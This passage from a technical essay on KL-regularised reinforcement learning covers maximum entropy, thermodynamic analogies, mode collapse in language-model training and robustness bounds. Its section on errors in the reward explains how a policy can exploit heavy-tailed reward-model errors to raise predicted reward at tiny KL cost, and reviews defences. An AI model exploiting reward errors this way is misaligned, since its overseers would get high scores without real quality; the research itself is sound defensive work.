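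Researchers with data from one environment need another way to choose among the rewards that fit the data. Belomestny and colleagues estimate the policy from demonstrations and then use a least-squares rule to pick one of these rewards. This gives the estimation problem a single answer but, as they point out, doesn't remove the ambiguity about what the demonstrator wanted.

### Measured averages and chosen rewards

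Maximum entropy is better justified when someone has measured an average. Suppose many rolls of a fair die happen to average 4.5 instead of 3.5. By Sanov's theorem, the frequencies of the faces were almost certainly close to a distribution proportional to exp(0.371k), where k is the number on the face, so about 35% of the rolls were sixes. The measured average determines the coefficient 0.371.

This is why Blumenthal and colleagues call maximum entropy a postulate in reinforcement learning. In inference, each coefficient in the exponent is set to match a measured average. In reinforcement learning, the reward is fixed in advance, and no measurement justifies the exponential form. If a designer gives an agent a reward of one unit per pip, with a uniform reference and β = 0.371, the agent's distribution is the same as the die's, but only because the designer chose that objective.

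An observer who knows an agent's average return and little else can use the maximum-entropy distribution as a best guess about the agent's behaviour. The guess is reasonable even if the agent's objective doesn't penalise deviation from a reference policy, because it reflects what the observer knows rather than how the agent chooses.

### Heat and work

β is 1/(kT) for a gas, but for an agent it is a number in a program, and the identity does not connect that number to the heat the computer gives off. Changing β from 1 to 100 changes the policy but has almost no effect on the electricity needed to run it.

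KL divergences have a physical meaning in the thermodynamics of information. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least kT log 2 of energy, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. *A Cost/ Speed/ Reliability Tradeoff to Erasing* (Gopalkrishnan, 2016) gives the general relation. If a system has distribution p over its states and its equilibrium distribution is p_eq, its free energy exceeds the equilibrium value by kT × KL(p ‖ p_eq). The divergence measures energy because p_eq is the equilibrium of a real system at a real temperature, whereas a pretrained language model used as π0 is not.

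Even for a physical bit, the KL charge of control theory differs from the work. Gopalkrishnan considers a bit that flips at random and so forgets its contents over a time τr. A controller must reset it within a time τe, and it can alter the flipping rates subject to a KL charge. The lowest possible charge is

log 2 − ½ log( 1 − exp(−2τe/τr) ).

This is 3.80 for a reset a thousand times faster than the forgetting, compared with 0.69 for a very slow reset. But the work in the same model is kT log 2 at any speed if the controller can raise the flipping rates without limit.

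The two quantities have similar formulas. With ΔF for the change in free energy,

work = ΔF + kT × KL(controlled process ‖ controlled process in reverse),

kT × KL charge = ΔF + kT × KL(controlled process ‖ default process in reverse).

The work depends on how the controlled process differs from its own time reversal, whereas the KL charge depends on how it differs from the default. Suppose a bit flips once a second by default in each direction, and a controller makes it flip ten times a second. The bit still spends half its time in each state, with no net flow between them, so the work in Gopalkrishnan's model is zero. The KL charge, however, is 10 log 10 − 9 = 14.0 per second. Conversely, a robot that follows a default of running its motors at full power drains its battery but incurs no KL charge.

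The amounts of energy are also tiny. A KL divergence of 100 would correspond to 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules at room temperature, which a 500-watt processor uses in about 10⁻²¹ seconds.

### Language models trained with a KL penalty

Text generation satisfies the conditions of the identity exactly, so the ideal policy for each prompt is the Boltzmann distribution over responses, with the original model as the reference. Papers on language models usually write β for the penalty weight, which is 1/β here, so a coefficient of 0.01 corresponds to β = 100. In training with verifiable rewards, a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The ideal policy then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^β but does not change the relative odds of any two correct answers. If the original model solves a problem by algebra three times as often as by geometry, so does the ideal policy.

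The Boltzmann formula gives every action some probability at the optimum, but training doesn't necessarily reach the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues from the formula that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, the loss of all but a few kinds of output. However, *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) lists several studies in which training on human preferences substantially reduced the variety of a model's output despite the KL penalty.

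A policy can come to favour some correct responses over others partly because it learns from a limited number of samples at each step. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, trained a toy policy over 300 possible responses, including two groups of 20 correct responses that were equally likely at the start. At each step they sampled 8, 16 or 32 responses and updated the policy with a version of GRPO, a common method that scores each response relative to the others in its batch. The two groups would have stayed equally likely with infinitely many samples, but with finite batches they drifted apart, generally further when the batches were smaller.

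Li and colleagues then ran 900 trials with groups of equal and unequal size. In 92.4% of them, one group became so rare within 1,000 steps that a batch contained fewer than one example of it on average. Only 2.6% of those groups recovered within the next 200 steps, because the algorithm can learn almost nothing from a response that no longer appears in the samples. The low recovery rate is the stronger finding, since the 92.4% partly reflects the design. In some trials, the smaller group started with only about 1.5 expected examples per batch.

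*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that without a KL penalty, and with small enough steps, GRPO and an older algorithm, REINFORCE, are certain to end up with all the probability on one option, even if several are equally good. The ordinary gradient raises an option's score in proportion to its current probability, so an option that gets ahead by chance pulls further ahead. The natural gradient would preserve the odds between equally good options, because it multiplies their probabilities by the same factor.

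Li and colleagues also tested real language models on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | None | 20.9% | 44.2% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 24.8% | 45.4% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | GRPO with replay | 24.9% | 46.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 36.7% | 59.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 37.9% | 60.2% |

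GRPO helped the smaller model much more on a single attempt than over eight, as we would expect if the eight attempts had become more alike. The replay method stores varied correct solutions from the original model and trains on them again when they become less likely. It recovered some of the lost variety without reducing accuracy on a single attempt.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a second cause from the shortfall formula, and better sampling would not remove it. A neural network can't represent every distribution, so it may be unable to represent the ideal policy. Suppose it can represent a varied policy that is correct 95% of the time, with a KL divergence of 1 from the original model, and a collapsed policy that always gives the same correct answer, with a divergence of 6. At β = 10, the varied policy scores 0.85 and the collapsed one 0.40. At β = 200, they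 score 0.945 and 0.970. Whenever β is above 100, the collapsed policy is closer to the ideal policy, even though the ideal policy is varied. An optimiser that finds the collapsed policy has then minimised the free energy as far as the network allows.

Many papers report falling entropy, which is harder to interpret. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a search agent whose entropy per token fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps and which stopped exploring. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites an empirical formula from Cui and colleagues, in which performance rises linearly as exp(entropy) falls. The ideal policy also loses entropy when it drops wrong answers, so a fall in entropy doesn't by itself show that training has missed the target. Entropy per token can also be low while many answers remain possible. At 0.070 per token, a 500-token answer has a total entropy of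 35, the same as a uniform choice among about 10¹⁵ texts.

The causes of the fall in entropy are more informative, because the formula for the ideal policy doesn't contain them. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) show that many common policy-gradient algorithms reduce entropy as a side effect, and that even numerical precision makes a significant difference. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies the limit on update size, the reuse of old samples and the variety of the training data as further influences. Both papers propose corrections that control entropy and improve performance, so better reasoning doesn't require severe entropy loss.

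A stronger KL penalty preserves variety but can lower accuracy. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a penalty coefficient of 0.04 (β = 25) delayed the collapse of GRPO training but substantially lowered accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds a similar trade-off in theory and in experiments, and concludes that the penalty helps when the original model is capable but can limit a weak one. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) omits the penalty, citing several papers that found it negligible or counterproductive for reasoning tasks. Without the penalty, β is not finite, and the model stays near its starting point only because training stops.

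*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and that the KL penalty only opposes it. It proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome. The explanation fits answers with unequal rewards. When answers are equally good, however, maximising expected reward does not favour any of them, and the collapse in the toy experiments came from the sampling and the update rule.

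### Errors in the reward

In training on human preferences, the reward comes from a model that predicts people's judgements. The KL penalty is also meant to limit the effect of that model's errors, by keeping the policy close to the kind of text on which its predictions are reliable. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study when this works. They write the predicted reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the error.

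The answer depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare under the original model. If their probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential, the reward distribution has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the predicted reward has a heavy tail, some policy achieves an average reward as high as we like with a KL divergence from the original model as small as we like.

Suppose the original model's responses receive a reward above t with probability t⁻³. A policy could copy the original model except that it produces rewards above 10,000 once in a thousand responses instead of once in 10¹². This raises the average reward by at least 10, for a KL divergence of only 0.02. Producing rewards above a million once in 100,000 responses also raises the average by at least 10, and the divergence falls to 0.0003. If these extreme rewards are errors, the true quality hardly changes,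 because nearly all responses are still what the original model would produce.

The failure also appears in the partition function. With a heavy tail, the average of exp(βU) is infinite for every positive β, so the soft value is infinite and no ideal policy exists, however large the penalty. With light tails, the penalty can work. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true quality of the ideal policy grows without limit as the penalty weight shrinks to zero.

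Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, mainly by scoring 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, although the evidence for one model on random sequences was ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring sequences found some with slightly higher rewards, but they were extremely improbable. Using the best of them 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. These results suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are also light-tailed. In practice, the errors are probably not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues also note that training may not find the harmful low-divergence policies, because many other kinds of policy also score highly.

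One response is to replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log Σ p(x)²/q(x). In the example, it rises from 13.8 for the policy with one extreme response in a thousand to 18.4 for the policy with one in 100,000, while the KL divergence falls. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments with heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the predicted reward closer to the true one than a KL penalty did. With a Rényi penalty, however, the optimal policy is no longer a Boltzmann distribution, and the soft value is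 no longer the logarithm of a partition function.

Another response is to limit the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses as the reward the predicted probability that a person would prefer the response to a fixed reference response. That probability lies between 0 and 1, so Z is at most e^β, and a policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 can change the average reward by at most 0.1.

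Two papers found that the KL penalty was unnecessary once something else controlled the errors. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) retrains the reward model so that it doesn't overestimate unfamiliar responses, and reports that a policy could then maximise the reward with no penalty and still avoid exploiting errors. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the KL penalty with a gradient regulariser used during training. The gradient regulariser did better, particularly with weak reward models. With the strongest reward model, the best method was a KL penalty with a periodically updated reference policy, as in the repeated solving of *EVAL*.

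### Regret and robustness

The identity gives an exact measure of how far a trained policy is from the ideal one. In a deterministic environment, β times a policy's shortfall in score equals its KL divergence from the ideal policy. Comparing two policies doesn't require Z, because Z is the same for both.

With rewards of 0 and 1, even Z is easy to estimate. If the original model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, then Z = 1 + p(e^β − 1). Suppose p = 0.3 and β = 100, so that log Z is 98.8. A trained model that is correct 80% of the time, with a KL divergence of 30 from the original, has a score of 0.50, so its divergence from the ideal policy is 98.8 − 100 × 0.50 = 48.8. A second model that is correct 75% of the time, with a divergence of 10 from the original, is less accurate but closer to the ideal, at 33.8. The ideal policy would almost always be correct, with a divergence of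 1.2 from the original.

The Gibbs principle also limits the damage from a wrong reward. Suppose the agent trains on a reward r but the true reward is r − δ. For any policy,

true expected reward ≥ score − (1/β) log [ average of exp(βδ) under π0 ].

If that average is at most 1, the policy's true reward is guaranteed to be at least its score. The soft-optimal policy has the highest score, so it has the highest guaranteed reward.

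No better guarantee is possible for this set of errors. For any policy, an imaginary adversary can choose δ = (1/β) log(π/π0), which makes the true expected reward equal to the score. Used as a reward, the same function makes that policy soft-optimal. In the choice between rewards of 0 and −1 at β = 1, the adversary subtracts 0.380 from the better action and adds 0.620 to the worse one. Both actions are then worth −0.380, so the agent can't gain by changing its policy. If the agent always took the better action, the adversary could subtract 0.693 from its reward.

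The same inequality, with the error X in place of δ, explains the results on heavy tails. For a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the deduction from the score is βσ²/2. For an error with a heavy upper tail, the deduction is infinite, so the inequality gives no guarantee at any β.

The bound also covers some changes in the environment. Let ρ be the probability of a trajectory's transitions in the new environment divided by their probability in the old one. The expected return in the new environment is the average of ρR in the old one, so the change has the same effect as setting δ = (1 − ρ)R. In the lottery between a sure 0.6 and a fair coin paying 1 or 0, with β = 5, suppose the coin later pays 1 only 40% of the time. The bound guarantees an expected return of at least 0.48 for the policy that was soft-optimal with the fair coin, and its actual expected return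 is 0.52. In related proofs published in 2022, Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine showed that maximum-entropy policies are robust to some changes in rewards and, with a modified reward, in transition probabilities.

Zorba and colleagues describe the robustness from entropy regularisation as minimal, which is true at large β. With two actions that are equally likely under the reference policy, the adversary can subtract at most (1/β) log 2 from either reward, which is 0.69 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 100. Raising β to get closer to the best return therefore removes most of the protection against errors in the reward.
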